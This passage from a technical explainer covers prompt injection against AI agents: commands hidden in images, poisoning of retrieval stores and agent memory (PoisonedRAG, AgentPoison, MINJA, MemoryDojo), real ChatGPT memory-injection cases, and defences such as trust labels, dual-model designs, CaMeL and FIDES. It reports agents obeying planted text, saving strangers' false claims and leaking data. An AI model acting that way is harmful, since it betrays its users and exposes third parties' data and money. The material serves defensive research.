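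Six of the eight agents worked only in a browser. They could also read the planted text in the page's code, so their results don't isolate the effect of pictures. The other two worked from screenshots and had full access to a computer. These are the attack success rates for those two agents, in per cent:

| Model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
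| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Both models are long out of date. The differences between sites are more informative, since both did worst with messages and email. There, the planted text arrived in the same form as the material the user wanted the agent to handle. On the BBC's site, pop-ups are unusual and the task was only to summarise the news.

Cao and colleagues tested this explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the browser agents. It attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. A planted command is apparently more effective when it resembles the work the user requested. Adding a warning to the system prompt had no consistent effect.

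Newer models resist these attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a large public competition, gives attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in other tool use. The computer-use figure may include attacks that did not rely on text in images.

### Turning text into pictures as a defence

Some models are less likely to obey a command in an image than the same command in text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two incompatible instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German, one as text and the other in an image. The models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often as the image. They could read the images, and nearly always followed an instruction in an image when no text instruction conflicted with it.

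Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between text and image attacks to training. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from written examples, while images usually appear as something to describe. Tests on models before and after instruction training support this explanation. For Qwen3.5-9B, the training raised the attack success rate from 2.4% to 69.0% for text but only from 0.0% to 4.8% for images.

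They turned this into a defence by having software convert every tool result into a picture of its text. To test it, they pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who spent a total of 144 hours on the problem. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo banking cases in which at least one attack worked:

| Model | Tool results as text | Tool results as pictures |
|---|---|---|
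| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The defence greatly helped some weaker models, but did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and little for the two models that already resisted best. It can also hurt performance on tasks where every character matters. On a software repair test, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56%, although Kimi-K2.6's did not change. The defence offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned bill.

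Liu and colleagues found that the benefit also depends on what the attacker wants. They asked questions about 191 documents and planted commands either to add a line to the answer or to replace the answer completely. These are the attack success rates for three of their six models, in per cent:

| Model | Add a line, text | Add a line, picture | Replace the answer, text | Replace the answer, picture |
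|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 | 47.3 | 30.6 | 0.2 |

Testing Qwen only with commands to add a line would wrongly suggest that pictures are safe. The way a command is presented also matters. When the command was on a separate page, the gap between text and pictures on Qwen was 37 percentage points if the attacker had one try at adding a line, and 3 points with eight tries. Larger type also made commands in pictures more effective.

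Attacks through images often fail even when the model can read the text. In one test, Gemini correctly transcribed 91% of the commands to add a line but obeyed only 38%. Qwen obeyed about 1% of commands in page images, but 42% when it received OCR transcripts of the same pages, even though the transcripts contained errors. An application that transcribes a screenshot before passing it to the model may therefore lose whatever protection the image gave.

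### Road signs, forms and handwritten lists

A model that ignored all instructions in images would be safer from strangers but would fail many ordinary requests. For example, a user might photograph their handwritten shopping list and ask the assistant to order everything on it. Because the user wrote the list and gave it authority through the request, it has the same authority as a typed list, despite OpenAI's default rule on images.

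If a user sends the assistant a photograph of a handwritten shopping list and asks it to order the shopping, the request shows that the user wants the items on the list, even though the handwriting cannot establish who wrote it. If a stranger emails the same photograph, the list has no authority. If the user's photograph also shows a flatmate's note about moving money, the request to order the shopping does not cover that note.

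The user usually didn't write the directions on a printed form. Still, someone who asks an assistant to complete one presumably wants it to follow directions to use capital letters or leave a section blank. That permission covers only how to fill in the form, so it doesn't extend to an instruction to send the user's bank password to the address at the bottom.

A road sign is a harder case because the user may never mention it. A highways department is not a principal of the software that drives a car, but a user who asks for a ride wants a safe and legal one, which requires following road signs. The request gives signs some influence over speed and route, but none over the destination or the passenger's payment details. The software still has to judge whether a sign is genuine and applies to this road. A stop sign printed on a T-shirt has the right words and colours but does not govern traffic.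 When the software is unsure about a sign, wrongly slowing down is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly speeding up.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the user's permission by keeping the page the same and changing only whether the user's message permitted or prohibited the kind of operation requested on the page. Gemini behaved roughly as a developer would want. When the user permitted the operation, Gemini carried it out every time, whether the page was text or a picture. When the user prohibited it, Gemini seldom followed the instructions in the picture.

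The other models did worse. Qwen nearly always followed the text version, even when the user had prohibited the operation. GPT-5-nano usually followed the text version when it had permission, but followed the picture far less often. This might frustrate a user who wants it to follow a handwritten list, as well as an attacker who puts instructions in an image.

Training a model to follow instructions in pictures more readily may also help attackers. Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, and the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The training taught the models to follow instructions in pictures but not to check who wrote them. A better training set would pair identical pictures with different authors and requests, so the model could not get the right answer from the picture alone.

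### Pictures as evidence

Users also send pictures to prove things. Suppose a buyer sends a seller's assistant a screenshot of a £600 bank transfer and asks for the goods to be sent immediately. The buyer could have changed the amount on the page before taking the screenshot, or made the picture with an image generator. A forged receipt can look just like a real one, so a convincing screenshot is weak evidence that the buyer paid.

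A screenshot also loses information that could help verify its source. A browser can check that it has a secure connection to a bank's web address, and a mail service can check which domain sent an email. A picture of the page or email keeps only the visible signs of these checks, such as a padlock or "verified" badge. A photo of a letter likewise provides no evidence that the agency named in the letterhead wrote it.

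The picture is still useful because it shows the assistant what to look for. The seller's assistant can search the seller's bank account for a £600 payment with the receipt's reference number. An assistant given an official letter can contact the agency using details from the agency's website, since a forger would have chosen the phone number on the letter. These checks also catch honest mistakes, such as a genuine receipt for a payment that the bank later reversed.

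### What signed provenance data establishes

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for recording where a picture or other media file came from. A camera, editing program or image generator that supports the standard can attach a manifest, a signed record of how it created or changed the file. The manifest includes a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents. Checking software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate is on a trusted list. If somebody has altered the picture without creating a new manifest, the hashes will not match.

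A valid manifest therefore ties the signer's statements to this file, but it doesn't prove that they are true, and still less that the words in the picture are. For a letter from a tax office, the possibilities include:

| Picture | What the check finds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A real letter, photographed with a camera that signs its pictures | A valid record from the camera | Whether the tax office wrote the letter |
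| A forged letter, photographed with the same camera | A valid record from the camera | Whether the tax office wrote the letter |
| A letter made by an image generator that signs its output | A valid record that software generated the picture | Whether it copies a real letter |
| An ordinary screenshot of a real letter | No manifest | Who made the picture, and whether the letter is real |

The check gives the same result for the real and forged letters because the camera recorded both correctly. A signature from the tax office itself would be much better evidence, if the checking software could confirm that the certificate belonged to the tax office.

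A missing manifest is weak evidence of forgery. Many cameras and programs never create one, and websites often remove attached data when users upload pictures. A forger can also remove a manifest that identifies a picture as generated. The absence of a manifest would be more suspicious if the picture supposedly came from an organisation that signs everything it publishes and had reached the assistant unchanged.

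Ordinary software should check the manifest, as it should any signature. It can then give the model the result, the signer's name and the signed statements that matter for the task. Even a valid manifest may include a title or caption that a stranger wrote, so the application should treat those fields as untrusted data too.

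## Retrieved documents and stored memory

A signed manifest helps only while it stays attached to the picture. Assistants also read text that software stored earlier, either in a company's document collection or in the assistant's own notes. When the model rereads this text, the sender's address, web link or manifest may be gone.

### How stored text returns to the model

Many assistants search a document collection before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model, a neural network that turns text into vectors, then computes a vector for each passage, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the software computes a vector for that too and picks the few passages with the closest vectors. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between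 the question's vector $q$ and the passage's vector $d$:

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}.$$

The application copies the text of the closest passages into the model's input.

This formula measures relevance and has no term for who wrote the passage or whether it is true. A false answer to a question is about as relevant as the right one, so an attacker who can guess the question can write a passage the search will find. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, describe an attacker who uses a public collection of emails to estimate what users ask for, then rewrites a message until it is similar enough to those requests. The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the target uses.

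With persistent memory, the assistant's software also writes to the store. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two functions. After session $t$, a function $U$ updates the memory $M$, and before the next session a function $\rho$ selects the entries $c$ that the model will read:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1}).$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the user's next request and $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, including its tool results. Anyone who can write a tool result can therefore influence the memory.

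*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four things that can cause an agent to write to its memory: an explicit instruction from the user, an automatic summary of a conversation, something the agent observes, and a memory that another agent shares. Only the first requires the user to decide that something is worth keeping.

Applications also differ in how they present the selected entries. In *MemoryDojo*, the software inserts them before the user's request. A stranger's text that first arrived under the tool label can then reappear next to the user's own words.

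### PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison

In early attacks, the attacker could add entries to the store. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), five planted texts per question achieved a 90% attack success rate in a database of millions of texts. The size of the database gave little protection because the system retrieves only the few passages closest to the question, so unrelated passages do not displace the planted ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts to one per question.

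*AgentPoison* (2024) extended the idea to agents that drive, answer questions and work with health records. With less than 0.1% of entries poisoned, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, and ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. *SMSR* (2026), a later paper on defences, explains that the attack depends on a trigger, which is text that makes the search select the planted entries when a query contains it. It reports an end-to-end success rate of 62.6% for the attack.

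### MINJA and shared memory

An attacker can get an assistant to save false entries to its memory without having direct access to the memory store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user of a shared agent does this just by asking questions.

One target is an agent that helps hospital staff look up patient records and saves past answers as examples to use with all users. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent through reasoning that links one patient's number to another patient's records. The attacker makes each question shorter than the last, so the entry the agent finally saves looks brief and plausible. A doctor who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data. The attacker is a legitimate user, but has no authority over what the agent tells other users.

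The original study reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that most data sets had attack success rates above 70%. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack under more realistic conditions. They started some runs with six genuine entries in the memory, two of them about the targeted patient, and varied how many entries the agent retrieved. These are the attack success rates:

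| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The genuine entries about the patient resembled the doctor's question more closely than the planted ones did, so they made up most of the results. Retrieving more entries brought planted ones back into the results.

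The test used only one pair of patients and two small, old models. Sunil and colleagues prepared 50 attack wordings, but some of their percentages are impossible with 50 trials, so the number of trials must have varied. They expect the attack to be harder still in a real hospital with millions of records. That may not hold for a newly admitted patient, because only entries similar to the doctor's question compete with the planted ones.

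### How a stranger's claim becomes the assistant's own note

Suppose a user has an AI assistant that pays invoices. A stranger emails the user claiming that a known supplier has changed its bank account, but the email contains no commands.

| When | What happens | What still shows the source |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | The mail tool returns the email | The sender's address, supplied by the mail service |
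| A minute later | The model summarises the inbox for the user and includes the new account | Perhaps a mention that the news came by email |
| End of the session | The memory software extracts lasting facts and saves the supplier's name and new account | Only the date, if the software saves it |
| Three weeks later | The user asks the assistant to pay the supplier, and the search finds the note | Nothing, and the note is in the assistant's own memory |

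The supplier's genuine invoice still shows the old account. A careful model might notice the conflict, but the note plausibly explains it, since suppliers do change banks. On Monday the model could have compared the sender's address with the supplier's, but three weeks later it no longer has the sender's address.

The loss can also defeat a good safeguard. Calling the number on file is a strong check only if a stranger couldn't have changed that number. If the assistant keeps contact details in the same memory, a second email could replace the supplier's phone number with the forger's, so the call would reach the forger.

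*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this provenance loss. The survey notes that the claim may survive intact while later parts of the system can no longer distinguish outside data from a user's preference or an authorised policy. Checking the note's wording cannot recover where the claim came from, because the summary left that out.

A model's own note deserves no more trust than the material it came from. Let $T$ mean that the supplier has changed banks, $E$ the email, and $N$ a note that the model made from the email alone. Then

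$$P(T \mid E, N) = P(T \mid E).$$

The note adds no information about the supplier beyond what is in the email, and the model may have copied the number wrongly. If the assistant had also phoned the supplier, the note would be more credible, but only because of the call. Likewise, three notes made from the same email count as one piece of evidence.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often summaries obscure their source. They had six small open models turn records of earlier tasks into memories, using a prompt that did not ask for sources. In test cases based on AgentDojo, 95.8% to 100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similarly authoritative. Larger models might do better, and so might these models if the prompt asked for sources.

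Turning off the memory feature doesn't fully prevent this. When a long session no longer fits in the model's input, the application replaces the older part with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traced planted text through such summaries to actions taken by released coding agents. A memory manager can decline to save something, but the summarizer has to process the entire session.

### Attacks on current agents

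Torres and colleagues tested false claims much like the one about the bank account. In one scenario, an email states that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. They ran 16 scenarios on five memory designs and four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and repeated each five times. Every agent already had memories from a simulated working week.

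The agents stored about 98% of the planted messages and acted on about 60%. The 60% figure may count only cases where the search found the planted memory. Ordinary injection text from AgentDojo was much less effective, affecting later tasks at most 16.7% of the time, partly because the search seldom retrieved it.

Messages that stated false facts or made polite requests were also harder to detect than commands. GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to look for injections, flagged only 6% of them, compared with 85% of the messages that gave orders. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, found none of either kind. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of answers towards the attacker's target. Poisoned memories that came through tool results or other agents did more damage than those that came from user input.

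*MemoryDojo* tracked planted instructions over many more sessions. Yang and colleagues built 155 series of tasks and planted one instruction in a tool result, usually in the first task. They then measured the share of later tasks in which the model served the attacker's goal. The table gives this share for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. For the optimised attack, a second model had improved the wording over several rounds.

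| Memory system | Similar tasks, simple attack | Similar tasks, optimised attack | Mixed tasks after about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti (a graph of facts) | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta (layered memory) | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora (facts linked to past sessions) | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

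The last column differs from the others in both the mix of tasks and the earlier conversations. But in otherwise similar runs, the conversations reduced the share of later tasks in which Letta retrieved the planted text from 55.7% to 7.9%. Genuine memories competed with the planted one, much as they did in the hospital test.

A low failure rate per task can still affect many users. For Memora, the 5.3% of tasks that went wrong were spread over 45.2% of the runs, so nearly half of these simulated users would have had at least one task go wrong because of a single tool result.

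In the invoice example, genuine memories may also offer less protection than these figures suggest. Many old notes might mention the supplier, but a note about a change of account is highly relevant to a payment, and older notes that conflict with it look out of date.

### Cases in real products

OpenAI introduced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024. Within three months, security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that untrusted content could create lasting memories, according to a press report quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*. He got ChatGPT to store a memory that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. Rehberger wrote in *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that OpenAI had classed the problem as a "model safety issue" and not a security issue.

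He then demonstrated a more serious attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS, described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The planted memory made the app send an attacker everything the user typed and every response, including in later chats. OpenAI's September 2024 fix blocked this way of sending data out, as Futurism reported, but untrusted content could still create memories.

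Using separate models to read web pages and manage memories did not fully solve this either. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a version of ChatGPT in which a second model browsed the web without access to memories. The researchers got that model to include instructions in its output, and ChatGPT followed them. The attacker's text could be in the comments under an article that a user wanted summarised. In a later case, SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* reported that the security firm Radware had also altered the agent's long-term memory.

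Ordinary companies now also try to influence what AI assistants remember. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported on links it had found in email traffic over 60 days, many of them behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking such a link opens an assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 real businesses, in fields including health and finance.

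These requests are labeled as user messages, although a company wrote them. The user who clicked wanted a summary and probably never saw the rest of the request, so clicking doesn't give the company authority over the assistant's future recommendations. An assistant that remembers a website as authoritative may also trust comments that strangers post there.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Its search relied on words such as "remember", so it would have missed attempts that were worded differently. Several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

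### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is to save the source along with the note. *Ground Truth First* (2026) quotes the survey of memory security as concluding that defences "cannot be retrofitted at retrieval or execution time alone". But the record has to identify the right author. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system, stores four provenance fields with every entry, including which agent created it and through which protocol. For the note about the bank account, that agent would be the user's own assistant, so a useful record would include the sender's verified address, the message identifier and the date.

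Keeping such a record takes little storage, but every tool and summary has to pass it on. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory that gives less weight to claims from the web. A false claim from a web page had no effect, but the same claim succeeded every time when it came through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. Tracking the claim to its original source reduced the success rate to zero. The test was small and artificial, and the system also rejected a true correction because it came from the web. A supplier that really had changed banks would therefore have to prove it some other way.

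Xu and colleagues limit an agent's actions according to the recorded source of its information. The agent can use a memory from an outside source to find information, but it can make a purchase only if the software itself has recorded the user's confirmation. No unauthorised purchase or similar high-risk action succeeded in their tests. That result depends on sources being labelled correctly and on users not confirming something by mistake.

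A model can also judge each note before the software saves it. Sunil and colleagues tried this with trust scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, of which 54 were malicious, and gave every accepted entry the highest score.

Torres and colleagues had a model score each note and then applied fixed formulas. In the middle of their three settings, a note's danger is

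$$V = t\,(1 - o),$$

where $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact, and $o$ measures how well the origin is known, with 0.2 for an untrusted email. The system rejects a note if $V$ is 0.6 or more. A stranger's instruction scores 0.8 and fails, but a stranger's false fact scores 0, whatever its origin. A separate test of usefulness would not reliably stop the note about the bank account, because bank details are very useful for paying bills. This setting still stored about 70% or more of the planted claims with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

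The strictest setting checks directly whether a note could cause harm, for example by redirecting messages. It reduced storage to an average of 15% on three of the models, but storage was still 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a check at retrieval brought the overall attack success rate below 12% on the three models and to 20% on Llama. The agents' answers became slightly less accurate. However, the system needs extra model calls for each memory, and Torres and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about the defence.

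Asking the user before saving each note would have exposed many of the companies' requests to be remembered, but it would also interrupt users so often that they might approve everything without reading it. An application could instead ask only about notes that affect payments, contacts or standing preferences. As with other approvals, the question should include a fact the attacker could not influence, such as the sender's verified address.

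Separate memory stores for each user would stop one hospital employee from planting entries for another. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* recommends this isolation, along with strong user authentication. However, the hospital would lose the benefit of shared examples, which was the reason for a common memory. Separate stores also would not protect against the invoice email, because the stranger's claim enters the user's own store.

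Making notes expire limits how long a planted one can do harm, but it also deletes true notes, and an attacker may need only one payment. An agent that uses a planted note can also write a copy with a new date. In *MemoryDojo*'s mixed tasks without earlier conversations, the share of tasks affected by the attack stayed at about 15% in Letta, even after more than 30 tasks, but declined in the other systems.

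Deleting the original planted note can also leave working copies behind. With the optimised attack on A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that contained planted text included entries written or altered after the original, and in 13% of them only these later entries contained it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that influence can survive rewording, so a search for the original text will miss some of these copies.

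To find them all, the software has to record which earlier entries and tool results went into each new one. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches such a record, secured cryptographically, to every entry. It also addresses attackers who plant harmless-looking pieces in several places and wait for the agent to combine them in a note of its own. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) objects that *MemLineage* never lets legitimate information from untrusted sources lead to an action.

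Deleting everything derived from a bad email can also remove good notes. If a weekly summary drew on 40 emails, the software would have to delete it or rewrite it from the other 39, which must still be available. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory is simpler but loses everything the assistant has learned since. Neither option recovers a payment the assistant has already made.

An assistant can also store less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories freely improves performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Bank details are easy to leave out of memory. The assistant can remember that the user pays this supplier every month and look up the account in a supplier list that only the user can change. This requires an extra lookup for each payment, and the user has to keep the list up to date.

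## Assigning trust by source

A supplier list protects payments when only the user can change it. Software can apply the same idea to every value an assistant handles by giving each incoming value an integrity label based on who could have written or altered it. The software carries these labels through each step of the task and checks them before any action that could do harm. It assigns an email's label before a model reads the email, so the email's wording cannot affect the label.

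### Labels and the combining rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba set out rules of this kind for shared computers. His model assigns users, programs and data to ordered levels of integrity. A program may not read data below its own level, because the data could corrupt its work, and it may not write to data above its own level. Under these rules, an assistant with the user's level could not open an email from a stranger, because the email would have a lower level.

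A milder variant, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers the program's trust level to that of the least trusted data it has read. The assistant could open the email but could not make payments afterwards. David C recommends nearly the same rule for language models: a model that processes information from a party should have only that party's privileges.

The rule for combining values is

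$$I(\text{out}) = \min_i I(\text{in}_i),$$

where $I$ is the integrity level and the minimum covers everything that went into the output. An output is therefore no more trusted than its least trusted input.

Let $W(x)$ be the set of people who could have influenced a value $x$. The trust level of $x$ is that of the least trusted person in the set. Anyone who could have influenced $x$ or $y$ could also have influenced a value computed from both, so the new value has the set $W(x) \cup W(y)$ and the lower of the two levels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that such sets can serve as labels themselves. If A, B and C can write to one document and B, C and D to another, all four could have influenced a text that combines them.

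The rule is very restrictive for language models because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's input affected which parts of its output. The safe assumption is that all of the input affected all of the output, so if the input includes one email from a stranger, the whole answer gets that email's trust level.

A label records only who could have influenced a value. It does not show whether the value is true, and a high-trust label does not give the source any authority.

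### Endorsement

Under the combining rule alone, a value's trust level can never rise. The assistant could never pay an invoice, because the amount comes from an outsider. Endorsement is the exception, in which software raises a value's label after a check or a principal's approval. David Clark and David Wilson included such a step in a 1987 model for business systems, which let outside data into the protected records only through an approved procedure that checked it.

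A useful check relies on something the stranger could not influence. The software might compare an invoice with the company's own purchase order, or accept an amount only if it falls within a limit the user has set. It should then trust only the value it checked, and only for that use. Accepting an amount for one payment doesn't make the rest of the email trustworthy.

Costa and colleagues mention a weaker method, in which a system raises a document's label after a classifier finds no planted instructions. They warn that relying on such detectors can dilute the guarantees. If the classifier missed a stranger's planted instructions, the document would get the higher label and pass the later checks.

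### The invoices with levels attached

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the supplier invoices in the inbox, and allows it to pay up to £500 without asking. The company could use three levels:

| Source | Who could have influenced it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The user | 2 |
| The company's supplier register | Finance staff | 1 |
| The sender's address, authenticated by the mail service | The mail service and whoever controls the address | 1 |
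| The email's subject, body and attachments | Anyone | 0 |

A stranger can write from any of their own addresses, but cannot make the authenticated field show a supplier's address without controlling that address.

The software looks up the sender's address in the register to find the supplier's account number. This number depends on the request, the register and the address, so its level is $\min(2, 1, 1) = 1$. An account number taken from the body would have a level of $\min(2, 0) = 0$. The amount comes from the body, so it starts at 0.

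Under the company's policy, the payment tool runs only if the account number and the amount both have a level of at least 1. Because the user has permitted small payments, the software can endorse an amount, raising it to level 1, if it is a positive number of at most £500 and the company hasn't already paid this supplier that month. For any other amount, the software asks the user, whose approval raises the level to 2. The user cannot approve a new account number this way. Finance staff have to call the supplier on the phone number they already have and then update the register.

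| Invoice | Level of account number | Level of amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| £320 from a registered supplier, to the account in the register | 1 | 0, raised to 1 | Goes through |
| £4,000 from a registered supplier, to the account in the register | 1 | 0 | Needs the user's approval |
| £320 from a registered supplier's address, to a new account given in the body | 0 | 0, raised to 1 | Blocked |
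| £320 from an unknown sender, to an account given in the body | 0 | 0, raised to 1 | Blocked |

A forged email inside the body of a real one would also fail. Even if it looks just like a separate record from a known supplier, it is part of the body, all of which has level 0. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes the general point that untrusted influence can make an action unsafe even if the content looks harmless.

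These results hold only if the model decides to make a payment before it reads the body, and most agents do not work that way. If the model reads the body first, the decision also has a level of $\min(2, 0) = 0$, as does everything the model writes afterwards, including an account number it copied from the register. A strict policy would then have to block every payment, so the assistant needs a way to plan the payments without reading the emails.

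### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

To summarise an email, the privileged model requests the latest message, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it when the privileged model requests it. The privileged model handles only the names, so a command in the email never reaches it. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories and the controller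 may pass the choice to the privileged model after checking that it is in the set.

The design keeps planted text away from the model that can use tools, as long as the controller has no bugs and the user doesn't paste hostile text into the request. Willison proposed it without benchmark results, and he himself called it "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

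### CaMeL

The dual-model pattern also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind found, according to Willison (2025) in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. A planted line in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker, even though its plan was correct.

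In CaMeL, the researchers' own design, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. For example, the policy might allow email to a known address and require the user's approval for any other. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor, explains that a planted command can change only a variable's value and cannot send instructions back to the privileged model.

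CaMeL guarantees that text read during the task cannot add steps to the program and that values reach tools only in ways the policy allows, but it does not guarantee that the values are true.

Its developers claimed in the paper that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but other teams have seen it complete far fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code of CaMeL and Progent on the same test cases as its own defence:

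| System | Successful attacks, out of 629 | Tasks completed under attack, out of 629 | Tasks completed without an attack, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 | 337 | 59 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 356 | 59 |

When there was no attack, CaMeL completed 30% of the tasks. That figure comes from a rival team that had to adapt CaMeL's code to the test, which may have lowered the result. But CaMeL's completion rate was also below 40% in the tests of AttriGuard and of strict data-flow tracking.

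### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed FIDES to keep the usual loop, in which the model chooses its next step after seeing the last result. FIDES hides only the parts of a result that would lower the conversation's trust level. The model might see an email's sender and date, with a variable name in place of the body.

The planning model can still learn a little about hidden text by asking a quarantined model a question and restricting the type of answer it can return. Suppose the user wants the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, and the planning model sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another hidden variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool.

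In FIDES, a label also records the type of a value. The policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text because one bit cannot hold a planted command. This is endorsement by type. Its weakness is that the label keeps the yes-or-no type when the software combines several answers, and 27 answers would be enough to specify any eight-digit account number. A careful policy would also limit how many questions the model may ask about the same text.

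Costa and colleagues prove that the labels can stop the agent from directly sending confidential data to people who aren't allowed to read it. An observer could still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls. Preventing that would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. After manual checks, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without policy checks, and none on FIDES with the checks. These are the percentages of tasks that the agents completed without an attack:

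| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The ordinary agent with checks also stopped every attack, so the security came from the checks. Hiding text let the agent complete more tasks under those checks. Averaged over the four areas, completion fell from 84% with no defence to 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, narrowed the gap because it handled variables better, completing 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES instead of 41%. Both models are now old.

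Two choices made the security result easier to achieve. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it, so their labels covered every attack. A company would have to work out in advance which fields a stranger could write to. Their policies also did not check the labels of a tool's arguments, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that the policies would stop a false account number. The invoice policy needs to check those labels.

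### Six design patterns

Both systems are examples of a more general approach. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build this in:

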